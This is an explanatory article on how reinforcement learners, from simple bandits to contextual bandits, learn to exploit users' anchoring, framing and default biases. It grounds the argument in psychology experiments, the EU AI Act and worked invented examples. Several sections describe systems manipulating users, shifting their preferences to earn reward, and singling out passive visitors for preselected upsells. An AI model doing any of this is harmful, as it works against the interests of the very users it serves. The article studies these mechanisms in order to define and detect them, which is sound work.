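# Reinforcement learners that learn to exploit the cognitive biases of their users

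## Background: learning from user behaviour, and the biases in that behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number, and the system's designers decide what it measures. In a board game, it can be a win. On a news site, in a shop or in a chatbot, it is usually a record of something the user did, such as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up. A system trained on such a record gets better at producing that behaviour, and it can do so in two ways that leave the user no better off. It can exploit a bias people already have, such as the tendency to leave a pre-ticked box ticked, or it can change what people want to something easier to supply.

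### Learning which option pays

The simplest learner of this kind is a bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard set-up, in which an algorithm chooses among a number of options, called arms, over a number of rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes a reward for that arm only.

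Suppose a news site has three headlines for one story. Headline A would get a click from 4 per cent of visitors, B from 5 per cent and C from 8 per cent, but the site does not know this. It shows each visitor one headline, scores 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and keeps an average for each headline. Always showing the headline with the best average so far can go wrong from the first visitor. If that visitor clicks on A, then A has a positive average while B and C are still at zero, and the site never shows B or C. So the algorithm must sometimes show headlines that look worse.

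One method, explore-first, shows each headline a fixed number of times and then stays with the one that has the highest click rate so far. With 1,000 showings each, the first 3,000 visitors click about 170 times, about 70 fewer than the 240 clicks C alone would have drawn. Such a shortfall is called regret, defined as the best arm's average reward times the number of rounds, minus the sum of the average rewards of the arms actually picked. Another method, epsilon-greedy, spreads exploration across all rounds by picking a headline at random with some small probability, epsilon, and otherwise picking the current best. Slivkins proves that with good settings the expected regret of either method grows at most roughly as the number of rounds to the power two-thirds. The bound on the expected loss per visitor therefore shrinks about tenfold for every thousandfold increase in visitors.

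The algorithm keeps only the averages, so it records the same 8 per cent for Headline C whether the headline wins because it is clearer or because it omits the one fact the reader wants to know.

A contextual bandit also receives facts about the user, such as location or age, before it picks an arm. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an arm to each context, rather than looking for one best arm. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) built an early contextual bandit for news, with clicks as the reward. It got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit without context.

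### Learning what pays later

A bandit treats every round as separate. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) puts the assumption exactly: the next context does not depend on what the algorithm did in this one. For a site whose visitors come back every day that is a large assumption, and the Markov decision process, the standard model for multi-step RL, drops it. The definition in Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has five parts, which a video service can illustrate:

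- States are the situations that can arise. Here the user either follows a certain series or does not.
- Actions are what the system can do: show a comedy clip, or show an episode of the series.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- The reward is a number for each step, here minutes watched.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

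The system tries to maximize the discounted sum of rewards, which is the current reward plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on.

Suppose a user who does not follow the series watches a comedy clip for 5 minutes, and the clip does not change her later behaviour. She watches an episode of the series for only 2 minutes the first time, but then she starts following it and watches for 8 minutes on every later visit. With γ = 0.9, always showing comedy clips is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 + …, or 50, while showing the series is worth 2 + 0.9 × 80, or 74. The reward-maximising policy therefore shows the series, giving up 3 minutes on the first visit to gain more on later ones. With γ = 0, the system is myopic. It counts only the next reward, so it shows the clip, which brings 5 minutes instead of 2. In this example, the series becomes the better choice once γ exceeds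 0.5.

The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the system counts. Discounting replaces a sharp cutoff with a gradual one by giving later rewards less weight. Murphy explains that 1 − γ can be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps.

Programmers do not have to build in the idea of an investment. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of long-run reward for every pair of state and action. After each step, the system moves the estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate available in the new state. At first the estimate for the series is low, because it brings in only 2 minutes. Once the system has recorded some 8-minute visits from followers, the higher value of that state raises the estimate for the action that led to it. Real services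 cannot observe a user's state of mind, but a policy can instead take the history of past actions and responses as its input.

### Why the reward is behaviour

Slivkins lists what counts as reward in various applications of bandits. In a medical trial, the reward is the health outcome, which is what the patient came for. In other applications the reward is a proxy, such as the number of clicks in web design, revenue in advertising, or whether the user followed the recommendation in a recommender system.

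Platforms learn from behaviour mostly for practical reasons. Learning by trial takes a great many rounds, and every visit supplies behavioural data at almost no cost. Platforms rarely get a user's considered judgement (what she would say she wanted if she knew the facts and had time to think), because somebody would have to stop her and ask. They therefore infer what users want from engagement, meaning observable use of the service, such as click rates and viewing time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this inference relies on revealed preference, the assumption from economics that people's choices show what they prefer.

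### Anchoring, framing and defaults

Over the past half century, psychologists have documented cases where the assumption fails. Here, a standing bias means a regular departure from a person's considered judgement that exists before any system acts on them.

Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate, even when the number carries no information. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up. Then they asked for the percentage itself. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. People also anchor on their own half-finished sums: given five seconds, school students put 8 × 7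 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 at a median of 2,250, and the same product in ascending order at 512. (It is 40,320.)

Framing is the effect that the description of outcomes has on how people choose between them. In Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same outcomes, described as deaths instead of lives saved. They read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group,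 22 per cent chose the first programme. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and to accept it when they think about losses.

The disease problem does not settle which of those answers is the considered one. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73 per cent, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, chosen by only 3 per cent, gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When a further group of 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better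 pair. Their choice can be treated as the considered judgement, and the first group's departure from it can be measured.

Framing and anchoring have both replicated well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten replicated consistently, including framing and anchoring. The other three, two studies of priming and one of imagined contact between groups, replicated weakly or not at all. According to Klein and colleagues' data paper, the anchoring test used questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in which people estimate a quantity such as a city's population after comparing it with a high or low figure, rather than the wheel of fortune. Yarkoni (2013), in *What we can and can't learn from the Many Labs Replication Project*, adds that the organisers picked some effects, including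 anchoring, because others had already replicated them repeatedly, so the success is little evidence about psychology at large. That seems right, and the earlier replications are reassuring for present purposes. In a later, broader round, *Many Labs 2* (2018), only 15 of 28 findings replicated. Both effects also appear outside questionnaires. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, found them among 400 people searching for the best setting of two dials with a software helper.

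A default effect is the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Consent was 42 per cent when people were non-donors unless they opted in, 82 per cent when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap. The opt-out and no-default rates did not differ significantly, which suggests that the opt-in default led some people away from the choice they would otherwise have made.

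The replication record for defaults is less clear, because the 2014 project did not test them and much of the evidence compares countries, which differ in other ways too. Countries with an opt-out rule have far more people on their organ donor rolls, but it is harder to say whether they save more lives. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of such policies, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors, including hospital infrastructure, behind the number of organs donated. A default changes the recorded choice more reliably than it changes the outcome. A learning system can miss this difference entirely, because it often measures only the recorded choice.

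### Behaviour as a record of wants

Because of these three biases, a person with the same wants can behave differently depending on how somebody arranges the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues show that behaviour can misrepresent what a person wants even when nobody has arranged the choice. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will take it away.

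Their model splits the user into an impulsive part, system 1, and a thoughtful part, system 2, whose preferences they treat as the user's real ones. The user meets a stream of items. After each item, there is some chance that system 2 will gain nothing from any more. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. In the model, she consumes an average of p/(1 − p) further items after she would have liked to stop, and each takes time she could have spent elsewhere.

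The table gives an example with invented numbers. A wanted item is worth 1.5 to the user, and the time each item takes is worth 1.

| Case | Items wanted | Items on impulse | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Content she wants more of (p = 0.5) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive content (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More compulsive still (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19, if she came | −4 |

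The two middle rows have the same session length, so a system that learns from session length cannot tell them apart. In the last row, the thoughtful part of the user foresees a bad evening, so the user stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues derive this pattern in general, with engagement climbing steadily until the user quits "cold turkey". This can happen without a greedy company, since the platform in their model aims only to make users happy and fails because it assumes that behaviour reveals preference. Engagement can also be a good guide, as it is when the bowl holds salad and the host should refill it.

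Users could try to correct what an algorithm has learned about them by behaving differently, but this takes a lot of effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that gains from each extra track it autoplays. If her impulses keep her listening to another kind of music three times as long, she has to choose that kind less than a third of the time before the algorithm stops favouring it.

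### Using a bias and changing a want

In all of these cases, the bias or impulse was there beforehand. Even a bandit can exploit it, without modelling psychology or planning ahead. If one of the bandit's options happens to include a high anchor or a pre-ticked box, and people choose that option more often, its average reward rises and the bandit picks it more.

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system's actions caused. The video example also covers this case if the two states are two tastes instead of two viewing habits, and the second taste is easier to satisfy. The arithmetic is the same, so a multi-step system with a γ above one half will give up some immediate reward to move the user from the first taste to the second. A bandit may also change users' tastes by accident, but it credits the resulting later clicks to whichever option it is showing when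 they occur, so it never learns to change tastes in order to get those clicks.

A researcher can test whether a system is using a standing bias by comparing what people chose with what they say they prefer on reflection. After a preference shift, this comparison may show no discrepancy, because people's considered preferences have changed along with their choices.

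## What counts as exploiting a user's bias

A system exploits its users' biases when its learned policy earns extra reward because those users depart from their considered judgement. Four conditions have to hold together:

- Control: the system chooses how the options appear, for example their order, their wording or which one is preselected.
- Reward: the system's reward rises when users respond in a certain way.
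- Departure: some of the users who respond that way would not have done so on reflection.
- Dependence: the system would have learned a different policy if users had always responded as they would on reflection.

Suppose an airline sells priority boarding on its booking page, and a bandit algorithm chooses whether the box for it starts empty or ticked. The algorithm's reward is 1 for each sale. The numbers below are invented.

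| Sales per 100 travellers | Box empty | Box ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers as they are | 8 | 30 |
| The same travellers on reflection | 10 | 10 |

The bandit learns to tick the box because doing so yields 30 sales instead of 8. If travellers always chose as they would on reflection, both versions would yield 10 sales and the bandit would not learn to favour either. Its policy therefore depends on the default effect, which accounts for 20 of the 30 sales it is rewarded for.

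### Five test cases

An employer might enrol all staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, 80 would want to save on reflection, 45 would join if they had to sign up, and 92 would stay in if they had to opt out. The default works through inertia, exactly as the ticked box does, but it enrols 12 more people than would want to save, whereas requiring sign-up enrols 35 fewer. The employer's fixed rule is not bias exploitation in the sense used here, because it involves no learned policy. A bandit rewarded for each enrolment would choose the same default, and it would be exploiting roughly 12 employees while helping the others. It would choose that default even if only 20 employees in 100 wanted a pension.

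*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates harmful designs from benign nudges by their purpose and by who mainly benefits. The bandit's purpose, if it has one, is to increase enrolments whether the design is harmful or benign, so we can distinguish the two only by who mainly benefits.

The second test is a maths tutor that learns whether to tell a pupil that she got six answers right or that she got four wrong. Pupils who read the first version do more exercises. If the reward is the score on a later test, and the pupil wants to learn maths, the wording counteracts a tendency to give up that she would regret. The policy depends on a framing effect, but her response does not depart from her considered judgement. If the reward is minutes in the app, the tutor may learn to combine the same cheerful wording with easy exercises, and pupils stay longer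 than they would want to. Because both tutors use the same wording, a reader could not tell them apart from one line of feedback.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example against the proposal to class all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that learns the best order for maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and the system would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

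A shop that ranks products by true relevance fails a different condition for exploitation. Suppose its reward is purchases that customers keep. Some customers buy the top item without looking further, and a few of them would have preferred the fourth, so their purchases depart from their preferences. But careful customers also save time when the best match comes first, and the shop would have learned the same order from them alone. If its reward were profit instead, it could learn that customers will buy almost anything in the top position, and put the product with the highest margin there.

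The fourth case is a dark pattern, a human-designed interface that subverts the user's choice. Zac and colleagues describe "confirm shaming", which makes people feel guilty for refusing an offer, and the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The designer exploits biases in the everyday sense, but the page involves no learning. If the company gives the page to a bandit as one arm among several, and the bandit settles on it because it works, the policy exploits the bias too. The user may notice no difference, but taking down the page is a remedy only for the designer's dark pattern. A bandit with the same reward will move on to the next arm that works through a bias, if it has one.

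The last case is a page that nobody meant to be misleading, where all four conditions can still hold. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to random visitors and keeps the one with the better results. This is the explore-first method with two arms, so the test and the rule for keeping the winner form a learning system. Harry Brignull, a designer who studies dark patterns, writes in Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* that a business will very likely adopt a version that proves more profitable with little further discussion, whether or not users understand what they are doing.

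Brignull retells an experiment by the psychologist Dan Ariely that shows how much such a test could reward exploiting a bias. Ariely offered 100 students a choice of two subscriptions to *The Economist*, web only for $59 or print and web for $125, and 32 chose print and web. He offered another 100 students the same two subscriptions plus print only for $125. Nobody chose print only, but 84 chose print and web. At those rates, the page with the print-only option brings in $11,444 per 100 customers and the page without it $8,012, so an A/B test on revenue would keep the print-only option.

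### Persuasion, personalisation and deception

Persuasion gives people a reason that still counts when they think it over. In 2013, the British government tested eight versions of a page inviting people to join the organ donor register, on more than a million visitors who had just renewed their vehicle tax. The sign-up rate was 2.3 per cent for the plain version and 3.2 per cent for the best version, which asked visitors whether they would have a transplant if they needed one and, if so, asked them to help others. Deceptive Design reports that the government's own advisers attributed the increase to a reciprocity bias, the sense that one should return favours. But the question also gives people a fair reason to sign up, and many of those who did would probably stand by their decision.

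Carroll and colleagues classify influence by awareness and consent. It is persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, coercion if they know but do not agree, and manipulation if they do not know. Awareness comes in degrees. Travellers can see the ticked box, for example, but few know that an algorithm ticked it because doing so increases sales.

Personalisation means choosing an action according to facts about the user, as a contextual bandit does. It becomes exploitation when those facts predict how easily the user will make a mistake rather than what she likes. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish recommendations that are based on a user's preferences and come with transparent algorithms and user controls from a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most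 likely to buy. A contextual bandit could learn either behaviour, because in both cases it is learning which action earns the most reward in each context.

Deception usually means intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A false claim that one room is left would hurry even a careful customer, so it creates an error rather than exploiting an existing one. But exploiting a bias may not require a falsehood. "Six right" and "four wrong" are both true. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

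### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues set out four dimensions that a definition of manipulation could use and the difficulties with each, but they do not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. A causal influence diagram, which is a graph of decisions, chance variables and rewards, makes this more precise. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. On the booking page, the path runs from the ticked box through the traveller's inattention to the sale. The control and reward conditions make such a path possible. A system may still fail to act on its incentive because it lacks data or training, and it is often unclear which variables and arrows belong in the diagram.

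In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One possible test, which they take from work by Kenton and colleagues on what makes something an agent, is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether its policy adapts.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is an unreliable way to measure it, because they may misunderstand the system and tend to say yes to such questions. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness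 more cautiously, as a good proxy that sometimes backfires. Exploiting a bias does not require covertness, since a traveller who knows about ticked boxes can still leave one ticked when in a hurry.

Harm seems the most obvious ingredient and is perhaps the hardest to define. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it, which requires a baseline. If the baseline is people's earlier selves, every change counts as harm, including learning the news. Any other baseline involves a judgement about which changes are good. Defaults that raise organ donation may be beneficial, but they arguably harm people by bypassing their deliberation. The departure condition requires less than harm. Someone who pays for priority boarding by mistake is barely worse off, and people sometimes choose things that are bad for them after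 careful thought.

### Whether exploitation needs intent

In ordinary speech, exploiting someone suggests intent, and several definitions also require some form of it. Zac and colleagues reserve "manipulation" for intentional attempts to influence people through a bias. Carroll and colleagues compare two other definitions. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional and covert, while Baron requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to reach it. Baron's definition fits the A/B test fairly well, because the company wants sales and does not look into how the winning page gets them.

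Carroll and colleagues see a problem with a definition that leaves out intent, because it would cover a system that tries a harmful action once while exploring, which looks more like an accident. They also see a problem with requiring intent, because nobody has agreed how to measure it.

The dependence condition avoids most of this difficulty. A bandit that ticks the box for one random traveller has not yet learned anything from the default effect, but it has once it keeps ticking the box because ticked boxes sell. A researcher can check this by changing the travellers' responses and retraining the bandit, without knowing what the designers intended. Strictly requiring the learner to plan would also exclude the simplest exploiters, such as a bandit that only keeps two running averages. That bandit would still pass the adaptation test, because it would stop ticking the box if ticked boxes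 stopped selling.

European law also does not require human intent. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques if "the objective, or the effect" is to substantially distort how people behave. The original proposal covered only intended distortion, and legislators added the effect later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Act's most recent amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this wording.

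The European Commission reads the Act's word "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if no human intended it. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it gives the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, and adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback can be gamed in the same way. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban, provided the company took suitable precautions where significant harm was likely. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

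The ban is still much narrower than bias exploitation. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission adds that the effect on each individual must be significant, so selling unwanted priority boarding to a million people would probably not qualify. The Act also compares the decision with what the person would have done without the technique, not with what she would have chosen on reflection. An employee who stays in a pension scheme only because of the default has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, even if she is glad of it. Dark patterns on online platforms fall under another law, the Digital Services Act. Its definition, as quoted by Zac and colleagues, covers distortion "either on purpose or in effect".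 A year after the AI Act's prohibitions took effect, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that no authority had announced enforcing them.

### Whether there is a judgement to depart from

The most serious objection to the definition is that people may have no considered judgement until they are presented with a choice. Few people have a ready-made view on priority boarding or magazine bundles. They form one when they see the page, and the default, the wording and the other options all shape it. On this view, Ariely's useless third option helped to form the students' preference rather than distorting an existing one. The shorter list did the same for the other group, and neither group's preference is more real than the other's. The departure condition would then fail, because there would be no prior judgement for a choice to depart from.

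One reply is that the judgement need not exist beforehand, as long as it comes out the same however the choice was first presented. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with two gambles, everyone who saw the combined figures chose the better pair. A researcher could do something similar with a web page by showing buyers both versions, explaining what they bought, giving them time and asking again. If the answers agree, they can serve as the considered judgement. If they still depend on which page people saw first, the definition leaves that choice undecided, which seems right.

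Defaults are simpler to check, because a page can be built without one. Johnson and Goldstein asked people about organ donation with no default, and the answers were close to those under the opt-out rule. Deceptive Design describes a Chilean study of more than 70,000 people in which switching the default from accepting cookies to rejecting them raised rejections by 86 percentage points. Testing a banner with no default would show which of the two rejection rates is closer to what people want. Frames are harder to check, since there may be no neutral way to describe an outcome, though one can give people both descriptions.

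Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they would like to behave, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. They concede that a platform may profit from ignoring the answers and that some of these wishes may be wrong to respect. Approval is also weak evidence once users' preferences have shifted.

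Even when a user has no considered judgement about a choice, we can test whether a policy depends on how the choice is presented. An A/B test on revenue would keep Ariely's third option whether or not the combined print and web subscription suited the reader, so the extra $3,432 comes from the students' sensitivity to an option none of them took. This does not prove that any of them chose badly. The objection that users may have no considered judgement is strongest for tastes that are still forming, such as a taste in news, and weakest for a subscription that a user has been trying to cancel.

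## How a bandit learns to use anchors, frames and defaults

The running averages that a bandit keeps are enough for it to learn to exploit a default effect, as an invented example shows.

### Three versions of a sign-up page

A company sells a premium plan and a basic plan. The reward is 10 for a premium sale and 4 for a basic one, and every visitor buys one or the other. A bandit chooses among three versions of the page, which differ only in the plan already selected when the page opens.

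| Version | Buy premium | Buy basic | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing preselected | 30% | 70% | 5.8 |
| Premium preselected | 55% | 45% | 7.3 |
| Basic preselected | 20% | 80% | 5.2 |

The first average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4, and the others are calculated the same way. The bandit starts without any of these numbers, so it first shows the versions at random. After 30 visitors to each, typically about 9 will have bought the premium plan from the neutral page, 16 or 17 from the page with premium preselected, and 6 from the third. From then on the bandit mostly preselects premium.

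Thirty visitors per page are enough because the effect is large compared with the noise. Each reward is either 4 or 10, so its variance is 36p(1 − p), where p is the share of visitors who buy premium. This is 7.6 for the neutral page and 8.9 for the premium default. After n visitors to each page, the standard error of the gap between the two averages (roughly, how far chance tends to move it) is the square root of (7.6 + 8.9)/n. At n = 30 this is 0.74, about half the true gap of 1.5, so the premium default will have the higher average roughly 98 times in 100. The number of visitors needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so an effect a tenth as large would take about a hundred times as many, or 3,000 per page, which is still not many for a large site.

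If the 30 per cent who buy premium from the neutral page are the same people who would want it on reflection, the default effect accounts for all 25 extra premium sales per 100 visitors, worth 150 in reward. Yet the program has no representation of defaults or hurried visitors. The same program would find the most profitable anchor if the company replaced the three versions with three crossed-out "original" prices, or the most profitable frame if it supplied three descriptions of one discount.

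*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) criticises existing recommenders for naively optimising measures such as click rate, and argues that the next generation should take account of cognitive biases. One of its examples is the decoy effect, as in Ariely's useless third subscription. Naive optimisation can already exploit such a bias, but a system with a model of the bias could also predict which default would work on a page it had never tried.

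Trial and error can also do better than theory. In an experiment that Deceptive Design describes, researchers working with the British tax authority sent 100,000 taxpayers one of five reminder letters. One said that paying tax means everyone gains from public services, and another that not paying means everyone loses out. The two did equally well, although the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains might have suggested that the second would do better. The most effective letter told people that they belonged to a very small minority who had not paid yet. People ran this test without a learning algorithm, but a bandit with the five letters as its arms would probably have found the same one to be most effective, whatever its designers expected.

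### Choosing whom to show the default

Many defaults annoy more people than they influence. In a second invented example, 5 per cent of visitors are passive, and 90 per cent of those keep a preselected premium plan. The other 95 per cent resent the preselection, and of these, 30 per cent buy premium, 60 per cent switch to basic and 10 per cent leave without buying. On the neutral page, both groups behave as they did in the first example.

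| Visitors | Nothing preselected | Premium preselected |
|---|---|---|
| Passive (5%) | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Others (95%) | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Everyone | 5.80 | 5.60 |

A plain bandit has to treat everyone alike, so it keeps the neutral page. A contextual bandit that can recognise the passive visitors preselects premium for them alone and earns 0.05 × 9.4 + 0.95 × 5.8, or 5.98. The company gains only 3 per cent. Premium's share of sales triples among passive visitors, from 30 to 90 per cent, but rises only from 30 to 33 per cent overall, which a manager looking at the totals might not notice.

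The contextual bandit also learns this quickly. By the same two-standard-error threshold, it needs about four passive visitors per page to establish that the default earns more reward from them, because the gap is wide. The plain bandit needs about 1,800 visitors per page to establish that the neutral page is better by 0.2.

The bandit does not have to identify passive visitors accurately either. Preselecting premium gains 3.6 if the visitor is passive and loses 0.4 if she is not, so it raises the expected reward whenever the chance that she is passive exceeds one in ten. Suppose a fifth of all visits come from phones late at night, and 15 per cent of those visitors are passive. The bandit will preselect premium for the whole group, since this earns an average of 6.0 per visitor instead of 5.8. Out of every 100 visitors to the site, 20 will see premium preselected, of whom 3 are passive and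 17 are annoyed by it.

Real users seem to differ in how strongly a bias affects them. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tried to remove the effect of an anchor from ratings users had already given, but the correction worked badly, most likely because anchoring varies widely across users and items. In *Personalized Detection of Cognitive Biases in Actions of Users from Their Logs*, Sinha and Asija (2022) proposed a way to infer from web logs which individuals are prone to anchoring or to recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever came last. They want to make these people aware of the bias so that they can correct for it, but a seller could use the same inference to choose whom to show an anchor.

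A contextual bandit can use any recorded fact that correlates with passivity, such as the time of day or the user never having changed a setting, so it does not need that inference. A language model can pick up similar cues from what a user writes.

### Costs that arrive after the reward

In the second example, the majority are spared the premium default because one in ten of them leaves at once in annoyance, and the bandit records a zero. Suppose instead that this tenth choose the basic plan today, then cancel next month and get a refund. The bandit records 4 for each of them, which raises its average under the premium default to 5.8 for the majority, the same as on the neutral page, and to 5.98 for everyone. Now even the plain bandit preselects premium for every visitor, although the company still earns an average of only 5.60 after refunds.

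Exploitation is likely when the algorithm controls the presentation and the presentation measurably changes behaviour. If a design would lose money on average, the algorithm also needs some observable difference between the people who go along with it and those who object. That difference can be smaller, or absent, when objections do not lower the recorded reward.

Some of these harms also affect the company, which gives it a reason to count them. At Twitter, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to send push notifications (*Is now a good time?*). Too many notifications can lead people to turn them off, which a bandit rewarded for each opened notification would not take into account. Their system improved user retention in a live experiment. A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of exploitation, though it also creates new opportunities for exploitation.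 It does not address harms that affect only the user. If a passive visitor pays for a premium plan for three years without using it, the company still records them as a loyal customer.

### Ratings that act as anchors

Many recommenders show a predicted rating before asking for the user's own. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the system displayed a prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings moved towards it.

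Those people had to remember how much they had liked a film. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, studied opinions as people formed them. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known television comedy and rated it out of 5. Some first read that a recommender system predicted they would rate it 1.5, and others read that it predicted 4.5. Both numbers were arbitrary. The first group gave the show 2.78 on average, the second 3.48, and people who saw no prediction 3.22.

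The effect was about as large when the prediction appeared after the episode, just before people gave their rating. This suggests that the prediction affects people's ratings more than their enjoyment of the show. If so, a system rewarded for high ratings could raise its reward by displaying high predictions, even if users enjoyed the show no more. Even a system trained only for accuracy benefits from displaying its predictions, because users' ratings move towards them and make them look more accurate.

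In two further experiments, a working recommender predicted each person's ratings and the researchers then distorted the predictions. In one, people rated television shows, and their average ratings differed by about half a point depending on whether the prediction had been raised or lowered by 1.5 points. In the other, 61 people rated jokes after the researchers had shifted the predictions by 0.5 to 1.5 points in either direction. Ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point of distortion. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), describes the effect as continuous and linear. That would make it easy for a learner to find, because even a small exaggeration brings some gain, and a larger one brings more.

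Distrust limits the effect. When participants in the first experiment were told that the recommender was in early development and its prediction was tentative, the high and low groups gave ratings of 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that could easily be chance. Cosley and colleagues found that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions. A recommender that exaggerates too much may therefore lose its influence, but perhaps only after it has collected many inflated ratings.

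No algorithm in these experiments learned to use the anchor. The recommender in the later two learned people's tastes, but the researchers decided how to distort its predictions. Similarly, the software helper that Gurney and colleagues tested learned about the dials but nothing about its human partner. Some participants, particularly those whose scores appeared as losses, relied on it too much and did worse.

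### Defaults in consent banners

Cookie banners have produced some of the largest default effects on record. In January 2022, Chile's consumer protection agency, SERNAC, tested six banners on about 70,000 visitors to its website and reported the results in its *Policy Paper on Cookies Consent Requests* (2022). Two of the banners differed only in whether the boxes for optional cookies started empty or ticked. When the boxes started empty, 86.7 per cent of visitors rejected the optional cookies, compared with 5.6 per cent when the boxes started ticked.

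That is a difference of 81 percentage points. The 86-point difference that Deceptive Design reports for switching the default instead compares the banner with empty boxes to the agency's control banner, which 98.6 per cent of visitors accepted. The control banner had an "accept all" button and no button for refusing.

Highlighting a button also had a large effect on what visitors chose. Two other banners explained cookies in identical words, but one highlighted a button for accepting the optional cookies and the other a button for rejecting them. On the first, 94.5 per cent of visitors accepted immediately, and on the second, 67.2 per cent rejected immediately. Slightly fewer visitors opened the cookie settings when the banner included the explanation, so the explanation alone did not make people more careful.

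The agency assigned the banners at random, so this is evidence of a bias and not of a learner exploiting it. A bandit given the same six banners and a reward of 1 for each acceptance would need about 160 visitors per banner to separate the control banner from the runner-up. It would settle on the control, which had no button for refusing. According to SERNAC, Chilean companies already commonly used that design.

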